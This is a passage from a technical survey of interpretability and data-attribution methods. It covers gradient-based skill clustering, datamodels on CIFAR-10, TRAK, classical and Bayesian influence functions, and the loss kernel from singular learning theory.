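Minniti and colleagues add that difficulty matters, and that it depends on what the network has already learned. A network can learn to compute x⁸ more easily once it has learned to square. They estimate that the time to learn a skill is proportional to its difficulty divided by its frequency. Among 64 parity tasks of equal difficulty, networks learned the more frequent ones earlier (a rank correlation of −0.80 between frequency and time). When a task was composed of simpler ones, networks learned the simpler task first if the two were about equally common in the data, but mostly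 learned the composed task first if it was five times as common.

The same target functions can thus lead to different learned units, depending on the training data, so even a perfect clustering method might not find one fixed list of skills for a language. Minniti and colleagues also derive a power law for the loss, but they assume that a skill's frequency falls as a fixed power of its rank, which they take to be the number of skills at its depth or nearer the root of the hierarchy. This assumption is already close to the power law in the original hypothesis.

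### Tokens that rely on several skills

Michaud and colleagues call their assumption of one skill per token "likely unrealistic". When they followed individual tokens across the Pythia models, the loss on most of them improved at several model sizes, which suggests that several skills contribute. A clustering can't represent this, because it puts each token in only one group.

Kangaslahti, Rosenfeld and Saphra (2025), in *Hidden Breakthroughs in Language Model Training*, avoid the problem by dividing up each token's loss. If training changes the weights by δ between two checkpoints, the loss on token x changes by approximately

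Σ (b·g(x)) (b·δ),

summed over a set of directions b at right angles to one another. They chose directions in which the average loss curves sharply and added a correction for the curvature. For each direction, they tracked its contribution to each token's loss through training and clustered the resulting curves. A token can therefore belong to different clusters in different directions.

They tested this on a small transformer that adds three-digit numbers. Clustering the ordinary loss curves separated the digit positions but not the digits that require a carry, which made up at most 51 per cent of any cluster. With the divided curves, the best cluster was 97 per cent carries. The comparison is somewhat uneven, because clustering separately in many directions gives more chances of a nearly pure cluster. But just one of the two leading directions gave a cluster with 90 per cent carries, which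 is stronger evidence that the division helps.

Kangaslahti and colleagues then trained a model with 40 million weights on English Wikipedia. Of the 26 directions they kept, 22 had at least one cluster they could describe with one or two parts of speech. The method needs frequent checkpoints from training, so it can't map a model whose developers kept only the final weights. It also groups tokens by when the model learned to predict them, not by whether the finished model processes them alike.

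Chrisman, Bushnaq and Sharkey (2025) use only the trained model in *Identifying Sparsely Active Circuits Through Local Loss Landscape Decomposition*. They compared the model's output on each sample with its output on another, randomly chosen sample, instead of with the correct token, and took the gradient of the difference. They then learned a set of directions in weight space such that a few of them could approximately reproduce each gradient. This method recovered the known components of several toy networks almost perfectly.

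In one attention block of an 8-million-weight TinyStories model, reconstruction with 100 directions had an error of 40 per cent. Chrisman and colleagues found most of the directions interpretable. One mainly affected the prediction of "you" after "Thank", and another affected the name predicted after "Lily and". Directions can therefore still specialise in particular output tokens when the correct token is removed from the calculation, because the gradient still depends on what the model predicts.

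### Gradients from larger models

Later studies apply these ideas to larger language models by using only the gradients of a small set of added weights. Low-rank adaptation (LoRA) fine-tunes a model by training small additional matrices while the original weights stay fixed. In *GradientSpace*, Sridharan, Ravikumar and colleagues (2025) clustered instruction-tuning samples by their LoRA gradients and trained a separate set of added weights on each cluster. Sending each new request to one of these sets improved results by an average of 4.2 per cent over an earlier method that compressed the gradients and combined several sets. Gradient similarity correlated little with similarity of meaning. The clusters are evidently useful for training, but this doesn't show that each one corresponds to a skill.

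*Teach the Way It Thinks* (2026) projects each sample's gradients onto the directions of a sparse autoencoder to describe how the sample would update a small language model. It uses the resulting vectors to select training data, but they could also define a kernel whose terms have readable descriptions.

Rosser (2026), in *Gradient Atoms*, decomposed the loss gradients of 5,000 instruction–response pairs in Gemma-3 4B, to which LoRA had added 2.2 million weights. Rosser first rescaled the gradients so that directions of high curvature would not dominate, and normalised them. Rosser then expressed each gradient as a sparse combination of 500 learned directions, or atoms, much as a sparse autoencoder represents an activation vector. A typical atom was active in about 100 pairs, so several atoms could be active in the same pair.

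For each atom, Rosser took the 20 documents that used it most and averaged the cosines between their original gradients. Only 5 of the 500 atoms scored above 0.5 on this measure of coherence, and 457 scored below 0.1. Rosser regards most of the atoms as noise or overly broad mixtures. The best ones corresponded to short factual answers, grammar editing, yes/no questions, simple arithmetic and sorting into categories.

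Rosser concludes that gradients group documents by task rather than topic, and that this reflects shared computational strategies. But the loss gradient depends on the response, and several of these tasks have distinctive forms of response, such as a single number or "yes". The groups may therefore reflect similar responses, just as clusters of next-token gradients may reflect similar next tokens.

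Unlike a cluster of tokens, each atom is a direction in which to change the model's weights, so researchers can also test how moving along it affects the model's behaviour. Rosser moved the weights along five atoms, in both directions and at five strengths, and counted how often the relevant behaviour appeared in answers to 100 questions.

| Behaviour | Coherence | Before | Highest | Lowest |
|---|---|---|---|---|
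| Yes/no answer | 0.647 | 39% | 51% | 0% |
| Code | 0.201 | 42% | 58% | 28% |
| Asking for missing input | 0.111 | 50% | 55% | 0% |
| Bulleted list | 0.103 | 33% | 94% | 0% |
| Numbered list | 0.103 | 58% | 59% | 8% |

The decreases are weak evidence, because a large enough change in almost any direction can damage a model until it stops producing lists or code. Rosser reports no comparison with random directions, and the model became incoherent at high strengths in the yes/no test. The rise in bulleted lists from 33 to 94 per cent is much harder to explain as damage. That atom had a coherence of only 0.103, so a group whose gradients have low similarity may still share a direction that controls the model's behaviour.

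## Data attribution as similarity: retrained CIFAR-10 classifiers

The gradient kernels of the last three sections describe how a network would respond to a small change in its weights. One can also change the training data, retrain the network and see which predictions change. This is the idea behind data attribution, which scores how much each training sample is responsible for a particular prediction. In *Datamodels*, Ilyas, Park and colleagues (2022) obtained such scores by training image classifiers from scratch several million times. They then used each image's list of scores as its feature vector to measure similarity between images.

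### Predicting a classifier from its training set

Their main experiment uses CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten classes, with 50,000 for training and 10,000 for testing. They trained 300,000 networks, each on a random half of the training images. The networks were small and the code was fast, so training one took 17 seconds on a single GPU. Each reached about 90 per cent accuracy. They trained another 2.85 million networks on random subsets containing 10, 20 or 75 per cent of the training images.

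For every network and every photograph x, they recorded the margin, which is the logit of the correct class minus the highest other logit. A positive margin means that the network classifies x correctly. They then fitted a linear formula for each photograph,

margin(x) ≈ θ₀ + Σᵢ θᵢsᵢ,

where sᵢ is 1 if training image i was in the subset and 0 if it wasn't. The list of weights θ is the datamodel of x. For random halves, θᵢ is roughly the average margin of the networks that had image i minus the average margin of those that didn't. The fit penalises the sum of the absolute weights, because a prediction probably depends on only some of the training images. Without this penalty, 300,000 networks gave less accurate datamodels than 10,000 networks did with it.

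The formula receives no information about what the images show. Its predictions on new random halves still had a correlation above 0.99 with the actual margins, which were averaged over 100 networks per subset. This correlation pools all the test photographs, so it partly reflects that some are easy and others hard whatever the subset. Ilyas and colleagues also plotted three photographs separately and found a strong linear relationship for each.

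Removing chosen images is a harder test of a datamodel than removing random ones, because the datamodel was fitted only on random subsets. For each of 300 test photographs, the researchers used datamodel weights to look for a small set of training images whose removal would make networks misclassify the photograph on average. The estimated set had 250 images or fewer, at most half a per cent of the training data, for about half of the photographs, and fewer than 40 for a fifth. When the researchers retrained networks without these images, over 90 per cent of the predicted misclassifications occurred. They also chose images by other methods, such as closeness in activations, but even the best of these had to remove more than 600 images per photograph to cause misclassification for a fifth of the photographs. These results suggest that datamodel weights identify training images that the prediction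 depends on.

For a given test photograph, the largest positive weights mostly belong to similar-looking training images of the same class, and the largest negative weights to similar-looking images of other classes. Ilyas and colleagues used these weights to look for test photographs with near-copies in the training set. They showed each test photograph to nine people, alongside its ten highest-weighted training images. For roughly 10 per cent of the test set, most of the nine agreed that at least one of the training images came from the same scene as the test photograph.

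### How the size of the subsets changes the scores

The weights depend on how much of the training set each network is trained on. Suppose only two training images help with x, and they are identical. The margin is 1 if a network's training subset contains at least one of them and 0 otherwise. If each image is included independently with probability α, the margin is 1 when the first copy is present and averages α when it is absent, since the second copy may still be there. The first copy's weight is the difference, 1 − α, which is 0.9 for subsets of 10 per cent, 0.5 for halves and 0.25 for subsets of 75 per cent. Removing one copy from the full training set would not change the margin, because the other copy would remain.

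Datamodels estimated from small subsets thus put more weight on images that belong to large groups of similar ones, while those estimated from large subsets put more weight on images that few others could replace. Ilyas and colleagues reach the same conclusion from simulations and from the images with the highest weights. For one test photograph, the datamodel estimated from 10 per cent subsets identified a set of near-duplicates that the datamodel estimated from 50 per cent subsets did not. No single subset size, α, is correct, so a map made from datamodels always reflects the researcher's choice of α.

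### Datamodels as feature vectors

Each photograph's 50,000 weights form a vector, and two photographs have similar vectors if the same training images help and hurt both. Ilyas and colleagues used the kernel exp(−‖θ − θ′‖²/2σ²), where σ sets how quickly similarity falls with distance. They applied spectral clustering to the test photographs of each class, using datamodels from 20 per cent subsets. The photographs in each displayed cluster share visible features, such as pose and colour. They showed the tightest clusters and gave no overall score, so the pictures don't indicate how coherent a typical cluster is.

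Principal component analysis of the same vectors gives stronger evidence, because the researchers tested the components by retraining. For a given component, they found the training images that contribute most to it and trained new networks without them. Accuracy fell on the photographs at one end of the component and rose on those at the other. The grouping therefore reflects how training produces predictions. Similarity alone could not establish this for the activation atlas or the gradient clusters.

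Ilyas and colleagues also compared datamodels with the activations of a network's last hidden layer. Ten directions captured 90 per cent of the variation in the activations, whereas 500 directions captured only half of the variation in the datamodels. The researchers conclude that datamodels are a much richer representation. Some of the extra variation could be estimation error, since random errors in 50,000 weights would also spread over many directions. But at least part of the difference is real, because the 76th datamodel component still grouped similar-looking images in both the training and the test set, and activation components beyond the tenth did not.

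A datamodel describes a training procedure rather than a single trained network. Networks trained on the same data from different random starting weights often disagree about individual samples, and a datamodel averages over these differences. It can show that predictions for two photographs generally depend on the same training images, but a particular network may still handle the two differently. Computing a datamodel also requires the network's training data and the means to repeat its training many times.

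### Comparing two ways of training

Each coordinate of a datamodel corresponds to a particular training image, so datamodel vectors from different training procedures can be compared directly, unlike activations. *ModelDiff* (Shah, Park and colleagues, 2022) uses these shared coordinates to find features that one training procedure relies on and another doesn't.

ModelDiff compares two training procedures by computing a datamodel for each test image under each procedure and scaling both vectors to length 1. Subtracting from the first vector its projection onto the second leaves the dependence on training data that is specific to the first procedure. Principal component analysis of these remainders gives directions u, each a weighted combination of training images. If the probability that each image i enters a random half of the training set changes from 1/2 to (1 + uᵢ)/2, a linear datamodel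 θ predicts that the average margin will change by ½θ·u. If these changes are large under one procedure and small under the other, u identifies a real difference in how the two use the data.

The researchers then look at the test images that align best with u, guess what the images have in common, and add that feature to other images. The table gives the resulting change in a class's average probability, in percentage points.

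| First procedure / second procedure | Added feature | Class | Change, first | Change, second |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| With / without random crops and mirroring | Spider web | Spider | +11 | +1 |
| With / without random crops and mirroring | Yellow polka dots | Salamander | +14 | +2 |
| With / without earlier training on ImageNet | Yellow square | Land bird | −4 | +12 |
| With / without earlier training on ImageNet | Human face | Land bird | +4 | −1 |
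| Less / more random noise in training steps | Black-and-white patch | Dog | +14 | +9 |
| Less / more random noise in training steps | Bright and dark rectangles | Truck | +7 | +2 |

The sizes are approximate, and the paper gives 11, 13 and 15 points for the spider web in different places. Still, every added feature changed the predictions of the two sets of networks by different amounts, and the set expected to change more did. These experiments on the inputs don't depend on accurate datamodels, so they are good evidence for the particular features, but they can't show how many differences the method missed. The two training procedures also differed in overall accuracy, with the largest gap, 89 against 64 per cent, in the comparison with ImageNet training.

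Shah and colleagues found similar directions when they kept only the images on which both procedures gave the same prediction, so datamodels reveal differences that a list of disagreements would miss. They used between 50,000 and 120,000 networks per procedure, although a tenth as many gave similar results.

### The influence function

An older approach estimates the effect of a training sample from one trained network, without retraining. Suppose the weights w minimise the average training loss, and one adds a small extra weight ε to training sample z. At the new minimum, the total gradient is zero:

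∇L(w) + ε∇ℓ(z; w) = 0,

where L is the average loss and ℓ(z; w) is the loss on z. Differentiating this equation with respect to ε, at ε = 0, gives

H(dw/dε) + ∇ℓ(z; w) = 0, so dw/dε = −H⁻¹∇ℓ(z; w).

H is the Hessian, the matrix of second derivatives of L, which describes how sharply the loss curves in each direction. By the chain rule, an output f(x) then changes at the rate

−∇f(x)ᵀH⁻¹∇ℓ(z; w).

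This is the influence of z on x. Removing z from n training samples corresponds to ε = −1/n. The formula resembles a gradient kernel, except that H⁻¹ gives more weight to directions where the loss is flat, because changing the data moves the minimum further in those directions.

The derivation assumes that H has an inverse, which fails if the loss has no curvature in some direction, as is normal in neural networks. Adam and colleagues emphasise that networks are singular, meaning that many different weights produce the same function or the same loss. The loss then has a valley of minima instead of a single one, so networks retrained on the same changed data can end up at different points in the valley and give different outputs on x.

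A common fix is to add a small constant λ to every diagonal entry of H, but the result can depend heavily on λ. Suppose the curvature is 4 in one direction and 0 in another, and the gradients for x and z are (3, 1) and (3, −1). Their inner product, weighted by the inverse of the adjusted H, is 9/(4 + λ) − 1/λ. This is 0.8 for λ = 1 and −7.8 for λ = 0.1, so whether z helps or hurts depends on λ. The Bayesian influence function avoids the inverse by sampling many weights in the valley. A later section covers it through the loss kernel.

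### TRAK and the linear datamodeling score

Park, Georgiev and colleagues (2023), in *TRAK*, look for scores that are nearly as informative as datamodels but need far fewer networks. They replace the network with its linear approximation around the trained weights,

f(x; w′) ≈ f(x; w) + g(x)·(w′ − w),

where g(x) is the gradient of the output. For the output, they use log(p/(1 − p)), where p is the probability of the correct class. With this choice, the classifier's loss equals log(1 + exp(−f)), the loss of logistic regression. The approximated network is therefore a logistic regression whose inputs are gradients, and statisticians have long had a good formula for the influence of a sample in that model.

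Like Yolcu and colleagues, Park and colleagues shorten each gradient with a random matrix. The resulting vector φ(x) had 1,000 or 4,000 entries in some of their tests. Random projections approximately preserve inner products. They also help with the singular Hessian. With more weights than training samples, the matrix that the formula inverts can't have an inverse, but with 50,000 samples and 4,000 dimensions it normally does. The score of training sample zᵢ for x is

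φ(x)ᵀ(ΦᵀΦ)⁻¹φ(zᵢ)(1 − pᵢ),

where Φ contains the short gradients of all training samples and pᵢ is the probability that the network gives to the correct label of zᵢ. The researchers average the two parts of this formula over several networks, each trained on a random subset, and set small scores to zero. The name stands for "Tracing with the Randomly-projected After Kernel", after Long's term for the tangent kernel of a trained network.

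Park and colleagues introduced the linear datamodeling score to test attribution scores. To compute it, one trains networks on random subsets of the training data and records their outputs on a test sample x. The attribution method predicts the output for each subset by summing the scores of the training samples in it. The linear datamodeling score is the rank correlation between predicted and actual outputs across the subsets, averaged over test samples. They used 100 random halves of the training data, with five networks for each, and 2,000 test samples.

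TRAK's linear datamodeling score on CIFAR-10 was about 0.36 with 100 networks, and 0.33 with 100 checkpoints from five training runs. These scores aren't comparable with the 0.99 reported by Ilyas and colleagues, because the linear datamodeling score compares subsets for one test sample at a time, while the 0.99 pools easy and hard photographs. Across several data sets, TRAK did about as well as datamodels that needed on average over 100 times as much computation. Influence functions did much worse, as did TracIn, which adds up inner products of loss gradients from checkpoints saved during training.

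A method can get a good linear datamodeling score even if its individual attribution scores are wrong, because each random half leaves out 25,000 images at once and errors can cancel in the sum. Park and colleagues also compared the individual scores with datamodel weights on CIFAR-10, counting only training images with a nonzero weight. The rank correlation was 0.26 for TRAK, 0.03 for influence functions and 0.00 for TracIn. TRAK is clearly better than the other two, but a map that used its scores in place of datamodel weights could still have quite different neighbours.

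### A prediction as a sum over training samples

Retraining measures what would have happened with other data. One can also ask how much each sample contributed during the training that did happen. In a single small step, as with squared error, each training sample moves the output at x in proportion to its tangent kernel with x. For a general loss, the error on sample j becomes ℓ′ⱼ, the rate at which the loss on that sample changes with the network's output on it. Adding up all the steps gives

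f(x) ≈ f₀(x) − η Σⱼ Σₜ ℓ′ⱼ(t) Kₜ(x, xⱼ),

where f₀ is the untrained network, η is the step size and Kₜ is the tangent kernel at step t. The final prediction is thus the initial one plus a contribution from each training sample. Domingos (2020), in *Every Model Learned by Gradient Descent Is Approximately a Kernel Machine*, proved a result of this kind and called the tangent kernel accumulated along the way the path kernel. A kernel machine is a model that predicts with a sum Σⱼ aⱼK(x, xⱼ) plus a constant, like the kernel ridge regression that Kaplan and colleagues used for superconductors.

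In his version, however, each training sample's coefficient is an average of −ℓ′ⱼ(t) weighted by Kₜ(x, xⱼ), so it depends on x, whereas an ordinary kernel machine has fixed coefficients. The result also requires infinitely small training steps. *An Exact Kernel Equivalence for Finite Classification Models* (Bell and colleagues, 2023) removes both limitations for classifiers. The weights move in a straight line within each step, so the output at x changes by exactly the average gradient at x along that line times the movement. The movement is a sum of training gradients taken at the start of the step. The kernel sum is therefore exact for steps of any size if it uses the average gradient for new samples and the starting gradient for training samples.

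To get fixed coefficients, Bell and colleagues treat the last operation of the classifier, which converts logits to log-probabilities, as part of the network. The loss is then minus one of the outputs, so its derivative with respect to the outputs never changes. They also need the untrained network to give the same output for every input, so they set the last layer's weights to zero before training. On a small artificial data set, the sum matched the network's outputs to machine precision. On handwritten digits, it matched only when they divided each training step finely, into 200 parts. The changing errors that made the coefficients vary are now inside the exact kernel, because with log-probabilities as outputs, the output gradient for the correct class is minus the loss gradient.

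This result doesn't mean that a network predicts by looking up the most similar training inputs. *Can neural networks extrapolate?* (2022), a discussion of Domingos's theorem, points out that the closest samples are responsible for the output of a kernel machine with a standard distance-based kernel. Such a kernel is chosen before training, whereas the path kernel is shaped by learning and exists only after training. In the artificial data set of Bell and colleagues, the contributions of training samples did not follow their distance from the new sample. The decomposition also isn't unique, since a different path between the same successive weights gives a different kernel with the same outputs.

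The contributions also don't predict the effect of removing a sample. Suppose the two identical images from before are both in the training set and together raise the margin from 0 to 1. They have the same gradient at every step, so each contributes 0.5. But without one of them, the network would learn the same thing from the other, and the margin would still be 1. Removing a sample changes the training path, which changes the contributions of all the other samples. This may help explain why TracIn, which approximates such contributions, did so badly against datamodels.

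### From attribution to similarity

Adam and colleagues distinguish attribution, which identifies the training samples a behaviour came from, from a similarity kernel, which measures whether the network handles two samples in related ways. Attribution is directional. A training photograph can be responsible for the prediction on a test photograph, but not the reverse, because the network never trained on the test photograph. The scores between two training samples can also differ depending on the direction. In TRAK's formula, the factor 1 − pᵢ applies only to the influencing sample, so a sample that the network already predicts with near certainty hardly influences others, although others may influence it.

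Averaging the scores in the two directions makes the table symmetric, but it may still not be a kernel. Ilyas and colleagues leave out a training image's effect on itself when they compute its datamodel. If two images have a weight of 1 for each other and 0 for themselves, then c = (1, −1) gives a sum of −2, but this sum can't be negative for a kernel matrix.

Using each sample's full list of scores as its feature vector always gives a kernel, which groups samples that the training samples influence in similar ways. If T is the table of scores, with a row for each sample to be mapped and a column for each training sample, the kernel matrix is TTᵀ. For example, two test photographs with scores (3, 1, 0) and (3, 0, 1) for three training images have an inner product of 9 and a normalised similarity of 0.9, although neither photograph influenced the other.

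A second option is to remove whatever makes the formula directed. Without the factor 1 − pᵢ, TRAK's score for a single network becomes φ(x)ᵀ(ΦᵀΦ)⁻¹φ(x′), which is a tangent kernel with rescaled directions. Likewise, if the output in the influence function is the loss on x, the formula without its minus sign is

∇ℓ(x)ᵀH⁻¹∇ℓ(x′).

This is already symmetric, and it is a kernel when H has only positive curvatures. Its feature vector is the loss gradient multiplied by H^(−1/2). In this form, it applies to any two samples, including two held-out ones, but a high value no longer means that one caused the network's behaviour on the other. Rosser's *Gradient Atoms* rescales gradients in a similar way.

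### Similar texts and responsible texts in language models

Similarity and responsibility also differ in models that handle text. Park and colleagues trained CLIP-style models on captioned images and looked for the training pairs that made a model associate a particular image with its caption. Removing the 400 pairs with the highest TRAK scores, less than half a per cent of the data, lowered the cosine similarity of image and caption by 0.36 on average. Removing the 400 pairs that the model represented as most similar lowered it by only 0.11. In one case, the most similar pair had a negative TRAK score, which suggests that it made the association harder to learn.

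They then fine-tuned mT5-small, a language model with 300 million weights, on short texts that state facts, and tried to identify the texts it had learned each fact from. Annotators had already marked the texts that express each fact. The researchers compared TRAK with TracIn and with BM25, a search method that scores texts by the words they share with a query. The second column gives the mean reciprocal rank, which is 1 if a marked text always comes first. The last column gives the fall in accuracy when the researchers retrained the model without the chosen texts.

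| Method of choosing texts | Finding the marked texts | Fall in accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| TracIn | 0.09 | not measured |
| TRAK | 0.42 | 34% |
| BM25 | 0.77 | 10% |
| The annotators' marks | – | 12% |

BM25 was much better at finding texts that state the fact, but removing the texts that TRAK chose did about three times as much damage. Even removing every text marked as stating the fact had little effect. Park and colleagues suggest that the model may combine facts from several texts or learn from their form. For example, a sentence about Bulgaria and Bulgarians could help it infer that a person from Korea is Korean. The experiment used only 50 queries and a small model, but the differences are large.

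This result affects how to interpret more recent tests on language models. Because retraining a large model thousands of times is impractical, researchers often check attributions against labels instead. For example, the 2025 comparison in which the text embedding GTE-Small did better than the gradient method LoGra relied on safety labels. On mT5, the method that better matched the annotators' marks was worse at identifying what the model had learned from. The same could be true for the safety texts, and only retraining without the selected texts would show whether it is.

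## The loss kernel: definition, estimation and a modular-arithmetic test

Adam and colleagues make thousands of small random changes to the weights of a single trained network and record the loss on every sample after each change. The loss kernel is the covariance of two samples' losses across these changes. Two samples count as similar if their losses tend to rise and fall together. Retraining, by contrast, shows which predictions depend on the same training data, but it requires training thousands of networks and describes the training procedure more than any one of them.

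The random changes favour weights at which the network still does well on its training data. The reason comes from singular learning theory, which Sumio Watanabe developed for statistical models in which many weight settings give the same function.

### Many weights, one function

The output of the network f(x) = vwx depends only on the product of its two weights, v and w, so the settings (1, 1), (2, 0.5) and (10, 0.1) all give the same function. If a product of 1 fits the data best, the weights with the lowest loss form a curve, and training can stop anywhere on it. The individual weights and gradients then depend partly on where training stopped. Large networks have many more ways to change their weights without changing the function.

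*The Local Learning Coefficient* (Lau, Furman et al., 2023) gives the standard definitions. A model is regular if different weights always give different functions and no direction in weight space leaves the predictions unchanged to first order. All other models, including neural networks, are singular. Near a minimum, the loss of a regular model is shaped like a bowl, and the Hessian describes that shape. The loss of a singular model may stay flat in some directions and rise very slowly in others, so the Hessian misses much of its shape.

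Lau and colleagues instead measure the volume occupied by weights near a minimum that have a loss within ε of the lowest value. This volume is proportional to ε for the loss w₁² + w₂² and to ε^(1/4) for w₁²w₂⁴. Making ε 10,000 times smaller therefore shrinks the first volume by a factor of 10,000 and the second by a factor of only 10. The exponent, called the local learning coefficient, measures the model's complexity. In a regular model it equals half the number of weights, but in a singular model it can be much smaller.

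Adam and colleagues conclude that the object to study is the whole low-loss region around the trained weights w*,

W_ε = {w : L(w) − L(w*) < ε},

where L is the total loss on the training set.

### The probe distribution

The region has as many dimensions as the network has weights, so nobody can compute averages over it directly. It may also contain distant solutions unrelated to the trained network. Adam and colleagues address these problems one at a time.

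The first step is to replace the sharp boundary with a soft one. Every setting of the weights gets a probability proportional to exp(−βL(w)), where β is a positive number called the inverse temperature. With β = 2, raising the total loss by 1 makes a setting about seven times less likely. A larger β has much the same effect as a smaller ε. The averages for all values of β contain the same information as the integrals over W_ε for all values of ε, and a Laplace transform converts one into the other. But in practice researchers pick one β, which blends many loss levels together.

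They then add a pull towards the trained weights, in the form of a Gaussian centred on w*. The result is the probe distribution,

p(w) ∝ exp(−βL(w)) · exp(−(γ/2)‖w − w*‖²),

where a larger γ keeps the draws closer to w*. Lau and colleagues had already used the same distribution to estimate the local learning coefficient. In Bayesian statistics, which describes knowledge about the weights by a probability distribution, this is a posterior (the distribution after seeing the data) with a Gaussian prior.

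The pull brings back some of the arbitrariness that the theory was supposed to remove. Its Gaussian measures distance in the weights, so the kernel can depend on how a function is parameterized. For example, the network f(x) = vwx computes the same function with trained weights (1, 1) as with (10, 0.1). Adding independent noise with a standard deviation of 0.01 to both weights changes the output at x = 1 by about 0.014 in the first case and about 0.1 in the second, so the losses react about seven times as strongly in the second. Adam and colleagues hope that a version defined for unlimited training data would be free of this dependence on parameterization, as the local learning coefficient is, but they don't construct one.

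### Covariance as a kernel

For two samples z and z′, the loss kernel is

K(z, z′) = Cov[ℓ(z; w), ℓ(z′; w)],

with w drawn from the probe distribution. Suppose four draws give sample P losses of 0.1, 0.3, 0.1 and 0.3, sample Q losses of 0.2, 0.6, 0.2 and 0.6, and sample U losses of 0.1, 0.1, 0.3 and 0.3. P and Q rise and fall together and have a covariance of 0.027. P and U have a covariance of 0, because U's loss is as likely to be high when P's is low as when P's is high.

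A sample's feature vector lists its loss at every possible setting of the weights, minus the mean of those losses. More likely settings count for more. The kernel is the inner product of these vectors, so its matrix is positive semi-definite.

The normalised kernel is the correlation coefficient between the two losses. It is 1 for P and Q, although Q's loss varies twice as much. Adding a constant to a loss or multiplying it by a positive number leaves the correlation unchanged.

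Before this kernel was used on neural networks, Iba's *W-Kernel and Its Principal Space for Frequentist Evaluation of Bayesian Estimators* (2023) defined it, apart from a factor of n, for ordinary Bayesian models with n observations. Statisticians had already used the underlying covariance matrix to assess how sensitive a Bayesian analysis is to individual observations. Iba's results mostly assume regular models, whose posterior approaches a Gaussian as data accumulate, so they don't automatically carry over to neural networks. Adam and colleagues add the restriction to the neighbourhood of one trained network and the use of the kernel for maps.

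### The Bayesian influence function

The covariance also has a meaning in data attribution. Kreer, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Bayesian Influence Functions for Hessian-Free Data Attribution*, ask how the average of some quantity φ(w) over the posterior changes when training sample i gets slightly more weight. Give each training sample a weight ωᵢ, normally 1, and let π(w) be the prior. The average is

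E[φ] = ∫ φ(w) exp(−Σωᵢℓᵢ(w)) π(w) dw / ∫ exp(−Σωᵢℓᵢ(w)) π(w) dw.

Differentiating the numerator with respect to ωᵢ brings down a factor of −ℓᵢ(w) and contributes −E[φℓᵢ]. Differentiating the denominator contributes +E[φ]E[ℓᵢ]. Together,

dE[φ]/dωᵢ = −(E[φℓᵢ] − E[φ]E[ℓᵢ]) = −Cov(φ, ℓᵢ).

This derivative is the Bayesian influence function. If φ is the loss on sample j, the derivative equals −K(zᵢ, zⱼ), multiplied by β if the posterior uses an inverse temperature. This requires only that we can differentiate inside the integral. Giving sample i more weight favours parameter settings where its loss is low. If the kernel value is positive, the loss on j also tends to be low there, so the average loss on j falls.

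Computing the loss kernel doesn't require inverting the Hessian, the step that made the classical influence function unreliable in singular models. If the posterior is a narrow Gaussian, the loss kernel and the influence function agree to leading order, and γ acts like the small constant that researchers add to the Hessian's diagonal.

The covariance can also change sign in the course of training, as *Influence Dynamics and Stagewise Data Attribution* (2025) predicts. Suppose the posterior is divided between two groups of weights, with a share q in one and 1 − q in the other. The total covariance is then the average covariance within the groups plus

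q(1 − q) · Δ · Δ′,

where Δ and Δ′ are the differences between the groups in the mean loss on the two samples. This extra term is largest at an even split, when a network is halfway between two solutions. If the new solution lowers the loss on one sample by 1 and raises it on the other by 1, the term is −0.25 at that moment and may outweigh a positive covariance within each group. A map therefore belongs to one stage of training.

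### Tests by retraining

The identity is exact for averages over the posterior, but ordinary training produces a single set of weights that isn't drawn from a posterior. Whether the covariance predicts the effect of changing the data therefore has to be tested. Kreer and colleagues did this on CIFAR-10 with a network of about 2 million weights. They retrained the network 100 times on random subsets and repeated the experiment with five random seeds. They compared the covariance mainly with EK-FAC, a classical influence function that approximates the Hessian with small matrices for each layer.

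The Bayesian influence function did about as well as EK-FAC, slightly better when the subsets came from a small pool of training images and slightly worse when they came from a large one. EK-FAC was about five times faster. Both did better than the inner product of loss gradients and TRAK, although TRAK used only one network here and improves with more.

The scores varied a great deal from seed to seed, and those of the different methods mostly rose and fell together. Kreer and colleagues infer that either the linear datamodeling score is an unreliable test or influence functions in general miss the real effect of individual samples. Two details of the set-up add to the doubt. The retrained networks went through their data once, while the network that supplied the scores went through its data eight times. The printed formula for the linear datamodeling score also correlates predictions and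 outcomes across test images within each subset, whereas Park and colleagues correlated them across subsets for each test image. Under the printed formula, a method can raise its score by predicting which images are hard, so the results are not comparable with those of Park and colleagues.

The method did worse on text. Kreer and colleagues fine-tuned Pythia-14M, a very small language model, on random halves of 4,096 passages from Wikipedia.

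| Method | Linear datamodeling score | Standard deviation |
|---|---|---|
| EK-FAC | 0.221 | 0.125 |
| Inner product of loss gradients | 0.198 | 0.109 |
| Bayesian influence function | 0.110 | 0.112 |

The 0.110 is the best result from a wide search over sampling settings, so the comparison, if anything, favors the method. Kreer and colleagues blame the sampling, which they consider immature for language models, rather than the kernel's definition.

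The strongest practical argument for the method is its speed on large models. For 400 training passages and 18 queries, it was about a hundred times faster than EK-FAC on the largest Pythia models tested, because it has no Hessian to prepare. But the compute it needs grows with the number of samples, because every draw requires the loss on all of them. *Jesse Hoogland's Shortform* describes this tradeoff as better scaling with model size but worse scaling with data set size. Kreer and colleagues did not retrain models at this scale, so the speed comparison is not evidence of accuracy.

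They also computed the normalised kernel between single tokens in Pythia-2.8B. "She" correlated highly with the French "elle", "3" with "three", and "objectives" with "goals" and "motives". These are selected examples, but the tokens in each pair differ, so a shared correct answer doesn't explain their similarity, whereas it may explain many of the gradient clusters of Michaud and colleagues.

In InceptionV1, the two methods sometimes gave influences opposite signs. For a photograph of a lemon, training images of oranges helped according to the Bayesian influence function but harmed according to EK-FAC. Kreer and colleagues suggest that both may be right. Oranges could help the network recognise fruit in general but make it harder to tell a lemon from an orange, and the sampling settings may determine which effect dominates. If so, they would also determine how coarse the groups on a map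 are.

### The diagonal and generalisation

A sample's similarity to itself, K(z, z), is the variance of its loss. In singular learning theory, the sum of these variances over the training set estimates a quantity called the singular fluctuation, written ν. At β = 1, the sum approaches 2ν on average as the number of training samples n grows, and 2ν/n is the expected gap between the model's error on new data and its error on the training data. (The predictions here are averages over the posterior.)

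Watanabe's information criterion WAIC uses the variance of each sample's loss, taken over weights that fit the data, to estimate the error on new data from the training data alone. *Statistical inference for quantum singular models* (2024) gives the formula as the training loss plus the sum of these variances divided by n, the number of training samples. The idea is that if a sample's loss varies a lot among these weights, the model depends on having seen that sample and would probably have done worse on it otherwise.

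For a regular model that can represent the true distribution, ν is half the number of weights, so the variances add up to the number of weights. In singular models, ν can take other values, and its geometric meaning is still unknown. The loss kernel extends the variance from single samples to pairs of samples, including pairs outside the training set.

The connection gives a reason to study the diagonal, but a computed diagonal isn't an estimate of the generalisation gap. The theory describes a posterior given n samples as n goes to infinity. The probe distribution differs from that posterior because it has an added pull towards w* and researchers tune β until the sampling behaves well.

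### Drawing weights with SGLD

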